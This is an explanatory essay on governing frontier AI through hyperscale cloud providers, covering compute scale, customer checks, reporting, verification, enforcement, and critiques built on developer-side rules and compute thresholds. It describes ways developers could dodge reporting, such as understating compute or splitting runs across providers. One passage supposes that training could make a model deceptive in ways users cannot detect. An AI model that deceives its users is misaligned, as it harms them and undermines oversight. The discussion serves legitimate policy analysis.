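# Hyperscale cloud data centres as chokepoints for AI reporting and safety practices

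## Hyperscale data centres and the practices that could be applied through them

A hyperscale data centre is a very large site full of computers, one of many that its operator runs around the world. The operators, called hyperscalers, are a handful of very large companies. The best known are Amazon, Microsoft and Google, which rent computing power to other businesses over the internet (cloud computing) and use a good deal of it themselves. Developers train and run advanced AI models in these data centres, so some researchers and officials want to treat them as a chokepoint, a place in a supply chain that most users must pass through and few actors control. Governments would require hyperscalers to secure their sites, know their customers, record and report very large computing jobs, and cut off customers who break the rules. Good practice would then spread through much of AI development without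 officials having to find and inspect every developer.

### Chips, operations and the size of a site

People in this field usually call computing power "compute". They measure it in operations, which are single calculations such as adding or multiplying two numbers, or in chips and the hours they run. AI work uses special chips called AI accelerators, such as Nvidia's H100 and Google's TPU, which perform enormous numbers of simple calculations in parallel. *Compute at Scale* (Pilz and Heim, 2023) describes how these chips fit into a data centre. Servers hold the chips, racks hold the servers, and fast network links join the racks into a cluster that can work as one machine. The data centre also has cooling plant, power equipment, backup generators and physical security.

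The chips do two main kinds of AI work, training and inference. Training uses data to produce a model's weights, a large file of numbers. Anyone who copies this file has, for most purposes, the model. Inference is running the finished model, for instance to answer a chatbot user's question.

A site in New Carlisle, Indiana, shows how large these data centres can be. Amazon owns the chips there, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, uses them. Anthropic is a frontier developer, a company that trains the most capable general-purpose models of its time. *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle*, by the research institute Epoch AI, uses satellite images, regulatory filings and press reports to estimate that the site has 1,037 megawatts of power for computing hardware alone and a capital cost of 39.3 billion dollars. The city of San Diego draws about 800 megawatts on average. The site's chips match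 the performance of about 818,000 H100s. In 2023, Pilz and Heim estimated that a typical new data centre used about 20 megawatts, enough for about 16,000 H100s.

A compute threshold, the point above which a legal duty applies, is usually a number of operations in one training run. A common figure is 10^26. One H100 performs at most about 2 × 10^15 operations a second in the 8-bit arithmetic that Epoch AI's *Methodology* uses, so a single chip would need about 1,600 years to reach the threshold. All of New Carlisle, at 1.62 × 10^21 operations a second, would need 17 hours. Real jobs run well below the peak rate, and at a third of it the site would need a little over two days. A job need not use the whole site, and operators often split large sites among many users.

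These numbers are rough and go out of date quickly. Epoch AI estimates that about 80% of its power figures are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. Its *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* listed New Carlisle first in early November 2026. By the end of the month, Epoch AI had Colossus 2, a Memphis site owned by Elon Musk's AI company SpaceXAI, ahead at 1,246 megawatts. According to Epoch AI, the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

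### Who counts as a hyperscaler

"Hyperscaler" has no settled definition, so a law that used the term would have to define it. The OECD's *Competition in artificial intelligence infrastructure* applies it only to Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024), which sets out the chokepoint proposal in detail, also counts Apple, ByteDance, Meta, Oracle, Alibaba and Tencent. Synergy Research Group's *US Rises Again as Synergy Updates Its Ranking of Hyperscale Data Center*, a market analysis of August 2026, adds CoreWeave, which most people would call a specialist AI cloud, meaning a smaller provider that mainly rents out AI chips.

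Heim and colleagues avoid the problem by using the term "compute provider" for any firm that owns or operates data centres and supplies compute, whether to paying customers or to its own AI teams. Under this definition, a company like Meta could not escape a duty by pointing out that it has no outside customers.

Not every hyperscale data centre is an AI site. Synergy Research Group's *Hyperscale Operators to Account for 67% of all Data Center Capacity* counted 1,360 hyperscale data centres at the end of 2025, and data centres in general are still used much of the time for banking, messaging, video and other internet services. The hyperscalers built and own the sites that hold almost 60% of their capacity, and they lease the rest.

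### How a developer obtains compute

The simplest way to get compute is to rent it by the hour. The customer opens an account, picks a configuration of chips and pays for the time. The three big clouds sell compute this way, and so do specialists such as CoreWeave, Crusoe, Nebius and Lambda. The OECD calls these "public" clouds, meaning that in principle any member of the public can buy from them, not that they are connected to government.

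A developer that needs tens of thousands of chips for a long period cannot count on finding them available, so it reserves them under contract. Oracle has a $300 billion deal to supply cloud computing to OpenAI. In May 2026, Anthropic took the entire capacity of Colossus 1, an older Memphis site, according to Epoch AI's *Colossus 1*. The site's owner, SpaceXAI, trains competing models.

A partner can also build data centres to order for an AI developer. New Carlisle is part of Project Rainier, Amazon's joint project with Anthropic. Albergotti (2025), in *AWS’ mega multistate AI data center is powering Anthropic’s Claude*, reported that Rainier had given Anthropic the use of a million of Amazon's Trainium 2 chips across Pennsylvania, Indiana and Mississippi, most of them used for inference. Amazon is also an investor in Anthropic. It invested a further 4 billion dollars in November 2024, when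 Anthropic named Amazon Web Services its primary training partner.

Finally, a developer can own its compute. Google runs its Gemini models in its own data centres, and Meta and SpaceXAI also have very large sites. Owners sometimes sell compute they do not use. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* lists Anthropic and Cursor, a maker of programming software, as users alongside SpaceXAI. A company can also own the chips but not the building. In a colocation data centre, one company supplies the building, power and cooling, and other companies install their own hardware, so the landlord, the owner of the chips and the developer may be three different firms.

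Who owns the chips affects whether a cloud provider could act as a chokepoint and monitor a developer. When a developer rents by the hour, an outside company controls its access to the chips. A developer that owns its chips is its own provider, so any duty on the provider falls on the developer itself. In intermediate cases, a provider that has built a whole site for one customer and holds shares in that customer can still switch the machines off, but it would lose a great deal of money by doing so. Outsiders frequently cannot tell which arrangement applies because, as Epoch AI notes, the deal behind a given site is often secret.

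### The practices at issue

The proposals cover six practices. Cloud companies already carry out parts of most of them for commercial reasons, so the table separates what they do now from what a rule would add.

| Practice | What providers ordinarily do now | What a rule would add |
|---|---|---|
| Protecting model weights | Guard the building, update firmware, keep customers' systems apart, run firewalls | A binding standard strict enough to stop state-backed thieves |
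| Identifying customers | Collect names, addresses, payment details and internet addresses | A know-your-customer check (KYC): who owns or controls the customer and, where required, what it will do with the compute |
| Keeping records of use | Store chip types, hours, power draw and network traffic for billing and maintenance | Common formats, fixed retention periods and terms on which a regulator may see the records |
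| Reporting large training runs | Answer legal demands for information | Reports without a prior request when a run passes a compute threshold |
| Checking that developers took required safety steps | Little or nothing comparable | Proof from the developer before a run, and a comparison of declared with actual use |
| Withholding compute from violators | Close accounts that break the terms of service | Refusal or restriction of service because a developer has broken an AI rule |

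The middle column is based on Heim and colleagues, who used the privacy policies of six providers, large and small, and six interviews with commercial providers between October 2023 and February 2024. This is decent evidence about ordinary cloud rental, but weaker evidence about a gigawatt site with a single tenant, where a private contract could limit what the provider sees.

The most familiar practice is security, which providers and customers share. Providers protect the building, the hardware and the network, while customers are responsible for their own staff, passwords and software. Heim and colleagues judge that this arrangement, done well, keeps out most opportunistic attackers but is "almost certainly inadequate" against well-resourced experts such as state-backed hacking groups. A stricter standard for providers would close only part of the gap, because a developer that is careless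 with its own staff, passwords or software can still lose its model weights.

Cloud providers hold plenty of information about their customers, but it does not reliably identify them, because customers can fake much of it and a credit card number does not reveal who is behind a shell company. Banks address the same kind of problem with "enhanced due diligence" on riskier clients, which can include commissioning intelligence reports on the real owners. Heim and colleagues think compute providers could do the same, since very few customers ask for enough chips to train a frontier model. A US export rule of November 2026 already requires chip suppliers to ask whether foreign data centres serve customers from China and certain other countries, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026).

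Record keeping requires the least of providers, because a company that bills by the chip-hour has to know how many chips a customer used and for how long. Reporting requires more, since the provider would share the information without being asked, but it has a precedent in laws against child sexual abuse material, which already oblige cloud companies to detect and report it.

Checking safety steps is the new practice, and some checks are much harder than others. The easiest is to require proof that the developer has notified the government of a large run before giving it access to the chips. It is harder to test what the developer has declared. If a developer claims to have trained several small models, and not a single large one that would exceed the threshold, the provider would have to use its own technical records to work out what kind of job the chips were running (workload classification)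 and how many operations the job used (compute accounting). Heim and colleagues consider both feasible for very large jobs. The hardest check is to confirm that the developer ran a particular safety test or kept a particular kind of data out of training. No provider can do that today without reading the customer's code and data, which cloud services deliberately prevent. Confidential computing, in which hardware hides the code and data from the operator but lets the customer prove chosen facts about them, may eventually make such checks possible without that access.

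Providers can easily withhold compute from an entire account, since they control the machines and already close accounts. They could also take milder steps, such as slowing a customer's access or pausing one job until the paperwork arrives. Blocking one model while leaving the rest of the account alone is harder because the provider cannot see which model is running.

### The argument in four steps

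The case for using large data centres as a chokepoint runs as follows.

1. Advanced AI needs a great deal of compute. Training and serving the most capable models takes tens of thousands of accelerators in purpose-built sites.
2. Few firms supply compute on that scale.
3. Those firms can observe, at least in outline, what their customers do with it, and they can refuse to serve them.
4. Rules on a few firms therefore reach many developers.

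Governments already use private companies to check or restrain others, and scholars of regulation call such companies regulatory intermediaries. Banks must identify their customers, keep records and stop suspect payments, and airlines must check passengers' identities and sometimes refuse to let them board. Heim and colleagues add that far fewer companies can host frontier AI than can hold a bank deposit, and that frontier jobs are so large that regulation can leave nearly all other customers alone.

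The first three steps must all be true of the same firms at the same time. If developers come to need much less compute, or can buy it from a provider outside the rules, the fourth step fails even if the large clouds stay just as large. If a provider can tell only that its chips are busy, the third step supports reporting but not much checking. The fourth step is only about which developers a practice reaches. A provider might confirm that every developer using its data centres had filed a safety notice without knowing whether the safety work behind the notices was any good.

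Supporters of the argument would make cloud providers intermediaries for AI regulation in general, while others would place the duties directly on AI developers. A third group objects to giving large cloud companies this role at all, and a fourth values the providers' control over compute mainly as a way to deny rival states access to it. Much of the disagreement depends on three factual questions: how concentrated AI computing is, what a provider can see of its customers' work, and whether that work can move elsewhere.

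## The case for governing AI through cloud providers

Governments have started to ask frontier AI developers to report their largest training runs, describe how they protect their models and hand over test results, but they often have only the developer's word for any of it. People who want cloud companies to act as regulatory intermediaries start from this weakness. Heim and colleagues worry that developers have growing incentives to obscure the truth, and they point out that the early rules in the United States and the European Union included no practical way to gather independent evidence. A cloud company could supply some of that evidence because it runs the machines and bills for their use, and it can also turn them off.

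The scheme is "not intended to replace existing regulations on AI developers but rather to complement them". A provider only has to make it harder for developers to get away with false reports, which does not require understanding a model better than its developer does.

### From customer checks to a full scheme

Microsoft made an early version of the proposal in May 2023, though the new duties would fall on cloud providers, including Microsoft itself. Its *Governing AI: A Blueprint for the Future* called for know-your-customer checks like those in banking, and for licences for the data centres that run the most capable models.

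That October, Egan and Heim (2023) worked out the customer checks in detail in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*. They count Microsoft's support as useful goodwill, but they also want outside experts involved to keep the industry from capturing its regulator. The US Department of Commerce would run the scheme, which would cover only customers using about as much compute as the leading models of the day took to train. In 2023 these included OpenAI's GPT-4, which cost an estimated 50 million dollars to train, so the checks would have applied to a handful of projects. The department would review the threshold regularly, because better training methods may produce a worrying model with less compute, and better defences may make the same model less worrying.

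Much of the case depends on a difference between selling chips and renting them out. A government can block the sale of a chip, but once a buyer has it, nobody can take it back or control what it does. A cloud provider, by contrast, knows how much compute each customer has used and can cut off access at any time. Governments can therefore write cloud rules that become stricter only when a customer's use becomes very large.

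*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) supplied the general theory behind governing AI through cloud providers. It argues that compute is easier to govern than data and algorithms, the other two inputs to AI, for four reasons. Large-scale AI work is detectable because it needs thousands of chips and a lot of electricity, usually in one place. Compute is excludable, meaning that whoever controls a chip can keep others from using it, whereas data, algorithms and trained models are easy to copy and share. Compute is also quantifiable in chips, hours and operations, and its supply chain is very concentrated.

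That last property, concentration, supports the cloud proposal less than it may seem to. Sastry and colleagues describe concentration mainly in designing chips, fabricating them and building the machines that print their circuits. A chip maker with no serious rivals can still sell to hundreds of data centre owners. Heim and colleagues argue that the cloud market is concentrated too, but that separate claim needs its own evidence.

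The paper has nineteen authors, some of them from OpenAI, who say they disagree about which compute policies, if any, would be desirable. The options they discuss range from compulsory reports by cloud providers to a system in which several parties must agree before a risky training run can start. They also list ways such policies could fail. For example, a small specialised model may be dangerous but need so little compute that a threshold aimed at frontier training would miss it. They accept this gap and recommend exempting small-scale computing from the rules to protect privacy.

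A month later, Heim and colleagues applied the theory to cloud companies. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023 and President Trump revoked in January 2025, had directed the government to make providers identify foreign customers and report those customers' largest training runs. Heim and colleagues wanted to extend these requirements to domestic customers, and to have providers check what developers declared and refuse service to violators. They describe four ways a provider could serve the public: security, record keeping, verification and enforcement.

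### Security

Heim and colleagues want to protect a model's training data, algorithms and design as well as its weights. The weights are the most obvious thing to protect, but a thief can also learn a lot from the rest. They also want protection against attacks that would shut a model down, since one widely used model may come to support dozens of critical services.

The provider and the customer share responsibility for security. The provider guards and updates its machines and disposes of old equipment safely. Many providers also offer customers tools such as encrypted storage, often at no extra charge. The customer still has to use these tools properly, decide which employees can open which files, and protect the data its computing jobs produce.

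When the cloud provider and the developer both do their part, an opportunistic attacker finds few weaknesses to exploit. Such attackers look for easy targets, like an unpatched server or a weak password, and move on if they find none. Large providers also spend more on security than most of their customers could, and every customer benefits. But a state-backed group has the money and patience to keep attacking the same developer, and it can look for a weak point in either company. Heim and colleagues therefore think current practice would fail against such groups. This is their expert judgement, and they did not test any provider's defences.

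*Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo et al., 2024), from the American research institute RAND, sets out a more precise scale of five security levels, each defined by the strongest attacker it should stop.

| Security level | Attacker that the protection should stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attempts |
| 3 | Criminal groups and hostile insiders |
| 4 | Routine operations by leading state hacking organisations |
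| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states |

Heim and colleagues do not grade providers on this scale. Protection that stops most opportunists but not state-backed groups would reach level 2 and fall short of level 4. The levels cover everything that protects the weights, including the developer's offices and staff, so certifying the data centre alone would not be enough for level 4.

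Under a security rule, the regulator would receive proof that a site meets the standard without needing to learn about the customers' work. American data centres that hold health records or military technical data already have special security duties, and many of those handling military data pay outside auditors to check them. A government could enforce an AI standard much as banking law requires a firm to get a charter before it can take insured deposits. It could also make security a condition of the licence to buy advanced chips. Only sites capable of training frontier models would need the strictest version.

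### Records, checks and refusals

Record keeping means that a provider stores information about its customers and what they use, ready for a regulator with a legal right to see it. Heim and colleagues suggest that regulators could routinely receive aggregate figures with names removed, and obtain details about one customer only for an investigation or a court case. If an AI system malfunctioned and caused large financial losses, and its developer had kept poor records or none, investigators could use the provider's records to find out who had trained the system and when. The same information, combined across providers, would help a government see which universities and companies lack access to compute.

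In verification, the provider uses the information to check whether the customer is who it claims to be and whether its use of the chips matches what it has declared. The provider warns the regulator when something does not fit and answers the regulator's questions. For instance, if a very capable model appeared although nobody had reported a training run large enough to produce it, the regulator could ask providers which customers had used that much compute. Heim and colleagues compare this to a selective tax audit, and propose spot checks for less risky work and continuous monitoring for the riskiest.

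Enforcement means refusing or restricting compute. If a government denies a developer a licence, for example, it can tell every provider not to host that developer's training run. A provider might also act on a violation it finds, under rules fixed in advance, and report this to the regulator. Heim and colleagues insist on separating enforcement from verification. A provider may have to cut off a customer because of police intelligence, even if it has noticed nothing itself, and a violation it does notice may call for an investigation or a fine rather than a shutdown. The separation also means that the company making an accusation need not choose the punishment.

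Some of this could happen without a new AI law. Providers could add safety conditions to their terms of service and enforce them as they enforce the rest. American regulators also have experience in making large firms police other businesses. *The New Gatekeepers* (Van Loo, 2020) describes firms that must reserve a contractual right to inspect other businesses, and must pressure or punish those that break the rules. A similar clause would be valuable at a giant site with one tenant, where the contract might otherwise prevent the provider from inspecting. Van Loo thinks such arrangements can help regulators who are short of resources, but warns that a badly designed one creates a large area of unaccountable authority.

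### One order, from reservation to report

Suppose a young company wants to rent 50,000 H100s for 100 days. In the 16-bit arithmetic that developers normally use for training, one H100 performs at most about 10^15 operations a second, half its 8-bit peak. At that rate, the order could perform about 4.3 × 10^26 operations in 100 days. At a third of that rate, it could perform about 1.4 × 10^26. Both figures exceed a reporting threshold of 10^26, so the provider knows before signing that the order may lead to a reportable training run. Egan and Heim note that orders of this size usually go through a sales team anyway. Someone has to find the chips, and the provider wants to know that it will be paid.

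The provider then identifies the customer. Under Egan and Heim's list, the company would provide its proof of incorporation and tax number and name its directors and board members. It would also name its beneficial owners, the people who hold at least a quarter of the company or otherwise have substantial control over it, and give their dates of birth, nationalities, home addresses and identity numbers. The provider would check all this against government registers and sanctions lists. It would have to alert the government to things such as money from an unclear source, close ties to a country of concern or a request for far more compute than leading models need.

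This customer passes. It declares that it will train one model with 1.2 × 10^26 operations and shows that it has notified the government. The provider opens the cluster only after that, and counts the chip-hours while the job runs. A customer with less predictable needs would trigger warnings, perhaps at 50% and 80% of the threshold, and would lose access at the threshold if its identity check was still incomplete.

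At the end of the 100 days, the provider's records show about 1.4 × 10^26 operations, somewhat more than the developer declared. This is no cause for alarm, because developers run experiments and restart jobs, and Egan and Heim say that a project's total compute may be two to four times what the training itself took. The provider confirms the declaration, so the regulator has accounts of the run from two companies.

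A dishonest developer could also exploit the same allowance for experiments by declaring a model of 5 × 10^25 operations, half the threshold, and using nearly the whole cluster to train a single model of more than 10^26. The recorded total would be 2.8 times the declared amount, well within the ordinary range. Comparing totals would expose only large understatements, so the provider would also have to work out what kind of jobs the chips had been running. If the pattern looked like one long training run, the provider could ask for an explanation, as a bank does about an unusual payment, and refer the case to the regulator if the answer was unsatisfactory.

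A developer could also rent half the chips from each of two providers. Each provider would then see about 7 × 10^25 operations, which is under the threshold. Heim and colleagues propose monitoring how fast a customer uses compute as well as the total, and using the same reporting format everywhere so that a regulator can add up the figures. Egan and Heim would let providers share information with each other. American antitrust law may restrict this because the providers are competitors, but cryptographic methods can identify the customers that two companies share without revealing the rest of either list.

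### The comparison with banks

Egan and Heim take their model from the rules against money laundering, which it closely resembles in several ways. American banks must identify their customers, look harder at risky ones, monitor accounts and report suspicious activity. They report to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network, a government agency that decides what to do, and they do not have to prove a crime first.

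Banking also suggests how cloud providers and their customers might respond to reporting rules. From 1972 to 1985, regulators did not enforce the rules for banks, and few banks complied. Reporting rose sharply after the Bank of Boston received a $500,000 penalty, but customers also became more evasive. Banks had to report transactions above $10,000 in a day, so people split large sums across several days or accounts. Congress later made this practice, called structuring, a crime. AI developers could similarly stay below a compute threshold by renting from two providers. Egan and Heim conclude that regulators should be willing to impose real penalties from the start, and might pay rewards to employees who report violations.

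Shell companies are another shared problem. In 2023, Egan and Heim hoped that a new federal rule would help by making companies in the United States disclose their real owners. In March 2025, the Treasury exempted companies formed in the country from it, so a compute provider would have to do more itself to identify who owns its customers.

The cloud proposal looks easier to carry out than bank oversight in one respect, the number of customers to watch. Financial crime compliance cost American institutions $40.7 billion in 2022, according to an estimate that Egan and Heim cite, largely because banks have so many customers and payments to monitor. A compute provider has so few customers large enough to matter that it could investigate each of them thoroughly, and a government team could check the provider's work case by case.

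The comparison with banks is weaker on what the intermediary can see. A bank can see a payment's sender, recipient and amount, which are mostly the facts that matter legally. A compute provider can see how many chips were in use and for how long, but the legally relevant facts concern the resulting model, which the provider ordinarily cannot inspect and has promised not to.

Banks also have a clearer idea of what they are looking for. Money laundering is a crime, and investigators have decades of experience with the patterns it leaves. Training a very large model is legal, and a dangerous project may look just like a harmless one in the provider's records. Nearly all the warning signs Egan and Heim list concern the customer's identity, money or foreign ties, and only the request for unusually large amounts of compute concerns the AI work. Their list would be good for finding a sanctioned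 company behind a false name, but much less useful for catching a respectable domestic developer that skipped its safety tests.

Finally, banks work within institutions that took a long time to build. The Financial Crimes Enforcement Network had a 2024 budget of $229 million, and an international body has set standards since 1989. Egan and Heim acknowledge that AI has no established equivalent. Their history also covers how many reports banks filed, but not how much laundering those reports prevented, so even the mature banking system is only partial evidence that a new one would work.

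### When the law should rely on a gatekeeper

Legal scholars have a more general test for proposals of this kind. In *Gatekeepers*, Kraakman (1986) asked when the law should hold people liable for misconduct that they neither commit nor mainly benefit from, but might be able to prevent. His examples include accountants and lawyers whose clients commit fraud. He set four conditions for such liability, which Zittrain (2006) later applied to internet companies in *A History of Online Gatekeeping*.

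The misconduct must be serious, and penalties on the wrongdoer must fail to deter it. Zittrain's cases involve people who post libel or share music online. A court may be unable to find them, and they often could not pay damages anyway. Frontier developers such as Google are few, rich and easy to find, so for well-known domestic developers the proposal does not obviously meet the second condition. It does better with foreign customers, shell companies and harm so great that no developer could pay for it. Supporters can also reply that fines deter nobody if violations stay hidden, and that providers would help to uncover them. The strength of this reply depends on how often developers would conceal a training run. Heim and colleagues base their case for expecting concealment on incentives, and evidence of actual behaviour would strengthen it.

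A legal duty is also justified only if the gatekeeper does not already have enough private reason to prevent the misconduct. The proposal appears to meet this condition, at least for its newer duties. Providers have good commercial reasons to protect their buildings and make sure that customers pay, but little reason to turn away a paying customer who has failed to notify the government of a training run. Even in security, a provider that invests enough to satisfy its customers may not invest enough to protect the public from a stolen model. Laidlaw (2010), in *A framework for identifying Internet information gatekeepers*, observes that gatekeepers usually do not benefit from the misconduct they could stop. A cloud provider, however, earns money from a violator's training run and sometimes owns part of the violator. This makes a legal duty more necessary but the provider less trustworthy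 in carrying it out.

Kraakman's most demanding requirement is that the gatekeeper can and will prevent the misconduct reliably, whatever the wrongdoer wants and wherever else the wrongdoer could go. A provider can switch off its own machines, but that stops a training run only if the developer can't find enough chips elsewhere. The history of file sharing is discouraging. Zittrain describes how newer file-sharing programs worked without the central services that courts had been able to shut down. The Supreme Court's 2005 ruling against one software company, Grokster, had no practical effect on the distribution and use of such programs. Supporters are right to stress that frontier training is much harder to move than a music file, because it needs a large building full of scarce chips, but how much harder depends on the market and can change.

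In Kraakman's account, a gatekeeper is someone other than the wrongdoer. But a developer that owns its data centres, such as Google when it trains a model on its own chips, would have to report its own violations. Heim and colleagues extend the duties to such companies, which is fair but gives the regulator no independent source of information.

The remaining condition is that legal rules can get the gatekeeper to detect misconduct at a reasonable cost. Whether this holds for cloud providers depends on the duty. In Kraakman's terms, a whistleblower reports suspected violations, a bouncer turns people away on simple grounds, and a chaperone has a close and continuing relationship with clients and watches what they do. A cloud provider could cheaply act as a bouncer by refusing to open a large cluster until it has seen proof of a government notice. Reporting a customer whose total use has passed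 a threshold would also cost little, because the billing system already records that total. Telling whether a developer has disguised one large training run as several small ones is closer to a chaperone's work. Judging whether its cost is reasonable requires evidence about how often the technical methods make mistakes and how much it would cost to investigate the false alarms.

Kraakman also considers the burden on innocent third parties. Most large customers will have done nothing wrong, and some will worry about a provider that monitors their computing use for a government. Supporters would limit this burden by covering only the largest users and by relying on records that providers mostly keep already.

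Even so, the wording of the duty could defeat its purpose. In the 1990s, American courts considered whether two online services were responsible for libel their users had posted. CompuServe escaped liability because the court believed that it did not screen what users uploaded. Because Prodigy did screen its message boards, the court held it to the stricter standard of a publisher. The judge recognised that Prodigy might respond by screening less. A law that punished cloud providers only for violations they knew about would give them the same reason to avoid checking, and confidential computing would give them a respectable way to do so. To prevent this, the law would have to require the checks themselves and protect providers that carried them out in good faith but missed something.

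## The case for placing duties on AI developers instead

Most laws on frontier AI place duties directly on the company that makes the model. That company chose the training data, ran the safety tests and decided which requests the model should refuse. If it sells access to the model, it can also see how people use the model. A cloud provider knows little of this and made none of the decisions that a safety law tries to influence, so supporters of developer-side rules see little reason to regulate developers through it.

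### Regulating the company that builds the model

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) set out a detailed version of this view in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment. They would regulate large AI companies instead of particular models or uses. Their sample wording covers anyone who spends more than $1 billion a year on developing general-purpose AI. A company above that threshold would answer for everything it does that could create a serious risk, including how it guards its secrets and vets its staff.

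Ball and Ramakrishnan think AI developers are more like banks than drug makers. Regulators can approve drugs one at a time because a drug stays the same after it leaves the factory. They supervise a whole bank because a failure in one part of it can make a safe financial product in another part risky overnight. The cloud proposal also uses a bank analogy, but it compares the compute provider to a bank that watches its customers. Ball and Ramakrishnan compare the developer to a bank that the government watches directly.

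Some of their examples would leave no trace in a cloud provider's records. A developer might have a very capable model without secret data about biological weapons, and a much weaker model with it. The two could be dangerous together even if neither is dangerous alone, and only someone inside the company would know that it has both. A company might also quietly abolish an internal safety oversight body without changing how many chips it uses.

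Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, look beyond developers to the people and organisations that use AI. They expect AI to spread through society gradually, as earlier technologies did, and they recommend resilience, which means making society better at preventing and absorbing harm wherever it comes from. A model asked to write a persuasive email cannot detect whether it is for an advertising campaign or a fraud, but an email filter can catch fraudulent messages whichever model wrote them. Narayanan and Kapoor also warn that drastic measures against superintelligent AI could do great harm if AI turns out to be an ordinary technology. Letting cloud companies block training runs seems to be such a measure. Reporting large runs is milder and might serve another of their goals, reducing uncertainty about where AI is heading.

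Ball and Ramakrishnan doubt that regulation can rely mainly on rules about how AI is used. If training has made a model deceptive, its users will rarely be able to tell, and they may be its victims. Rules on use can also apply to far more people than rules on developers. HB 1709, a 2025 Texas bill, might have required a business that advertised a job on social media to write an impact assessment, because an algorithm decides who sees the advertisement.

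Developers' inside knowledge also complicates the case for placing duties on them, because a company that alone knows what its model can do can keep quiet about it. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that the public will depend on large developers for such information for the foreseeable future, even under strong regulation, and concede that this "may be disturbing".

### Why training compute is an imperfect sign of risk

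Rules for cloud providers need a trigger that providers can observe, and training compute is the obvious choice. In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, Hooker (2024) argues that compute is a bad trigger because its relationship to risk is uncertain and changes quickly.

One reason is that training methods improve. Developers get more capability out of each operation because they have learned to remove duplicate and low-quality text from their data and to train more efficiently. In one of Hooker's examples, Aya 23, with 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up its weights), easily outperformed BLOOM, which has 176 billion. Comparisons like this are good evidence that a fixed threshold goes out of date, but weaker evidence about how compute relates to capability, because they are based on parameters rather than operations. A small model can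 use a lot of compute if its developer trains it on enough text. Aya 23 also came out almost two years after BLOOM, and both were far below any legal threshold.

Developers also now spend a larger share of their compute after pre-training, the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text. When governments first adopted thresholds, the standard view was that pre-training took about 99% of the total. By mid-2025, according to Ball and Ramakrishnan, industry observers thought later stages took 10 to 20%. A threshold can include this work, but lawmakers then have to decide what counts, such as compute from a run that failed halfway and restarted from a saved copy, or compute that one model used to generate training data for another. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) recommends counting repeated and discarded work, because developers could otherwise leave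 out large parts of a project.

It also recommends counting the compute behind any "teacher" model. In distillation, a developer trains a smaller model on the output of a larger one, the teacher. The law firm Fenwick explains in *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute* that the smaller model can be nearly as capable even if its own training uses fewer than 10^25 operations.

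The compute a model uses to answer a question can matter as much as the compute used to train it. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, which works through a problem before replying and tends to do better the longer it works. The same model is therefore more capable for someone who can pay for more inference, even though its training compute hasn't changed. A smaller version, o1-mini, beat many frontier models at mathematics and coding. Ball and Ramakrishnan think o1-mini would almost certainly have escaped SB 1047, a 2024 California bill with a threshold of 10^26 operations.

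Thresholds also miss small specialised models, as Sastry and colleagues accept. A developer can make one by fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on a narrow set of data. Fine-tuning typically takes less than 1% of the compute of pre-training, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). Someone could fine-tune a freely available model on data about pathogens and stay far below any threshold.

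Hooker adds that no government has properly justified its choice of 10^25 or 10^26. She proposes adjusting the threshold automatically to cover a set percentage of each year's models, and combining compute with other measures in a risk index. Cohere, an AI developer whose research lab Hooker led, promoted these ideas to policymakers in a primer called *The Limits of Thresholds*. Cohere has a commercial interest in how such rules turn out, but that does not make the technical points wrong.

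### A first filter

Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, agree that compute is an imperfect measure of risk. They recommend it only as a first filter, to pick out models that deserve further scrutiny. That scrutiny, including tests of the model's capabilities, should then determine what safeguards the developer needs. Compute works as a first filter because outsiders can verify it and developers can estimate it before training starts, when there is no model to test. They therefore see capability thresholds as a supplement to compute thresholds, and call compute "one tool among many".

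This answers a good part of Hooker's criticism. If the filter catches a harmless model, the developer files a notice, runs some tests and carries on. Missing a dangerous model is more serious, because then nobody examines it. The filter could miss distilled models, fine-tuned models and small models that use a lot of compute on each answer.

How often that happens depends on where new dangers first appear. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, written when GPT-4 was still a leading model, observed that the frontier language models had consistently been those trained with the most compute. If so, new dangers would probably appear first in models above the threshold and later in smaller ones. o1 weakened this argument because its gains came largely from reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and longer thinking. But a filter aimed at the largest projects can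 still give early warning, even if it is bad at finding all the developers who catch up later.

A fixed threshold also catches more models every year. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecasts that 165 models will exceed 10^25 operations by the end of 2028, and 81 will exceed 10^26. Even if each notice took little work, reading all of them would be a lot of work for a small government office. Raising the threshold would keep the number down but let more dangerous models through.

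These problems also affect most laws on developers, which use the same compute thresholds. But a law on developers can add other triggers, such as revenue, research spending or test results. A cloud provider can measure what a customer spends on the provider's chips, but it cannot measure the customer's wage bill or the abilities of its model. So if training compute becomes a worse sign of risk, the cloud proposal would lose more of its effectiveness than the developer laws would.

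### What the law requires at the end of 2026

The main laws that place duties on AI developers are in the European Union and three American states. The table's EU entries are based on the text of the AI Act, and its state entries are based on two summaries, Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* and The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*.

| Law | Who it binds | What they must report or publish | Status in December 2026 |
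|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules on general-purpose models | Companies that supply these models in the EU; the strictest duties normally start at 10^25 operations | Technical documentation, including training compute; a notice when a model meets the threshold; serious incidents | Applies since August 2025 |
| California SB 53 | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations; further duties above $500 million in annual revenue | A safety framework; critical safety incidents within 15 days | In force since January 2026 |
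| New York RAISE Act | The same thresholds as California | A safety framework; transparency reports on models; critical safety incidents within 72 hours | Takes effect on 1 January 2027; registration is open |
| Illinois SB 315 | Frontier developers, on terms similar to California's | Similar to California, with independent compliance audits as well | Takes effect at the start of 2027 |

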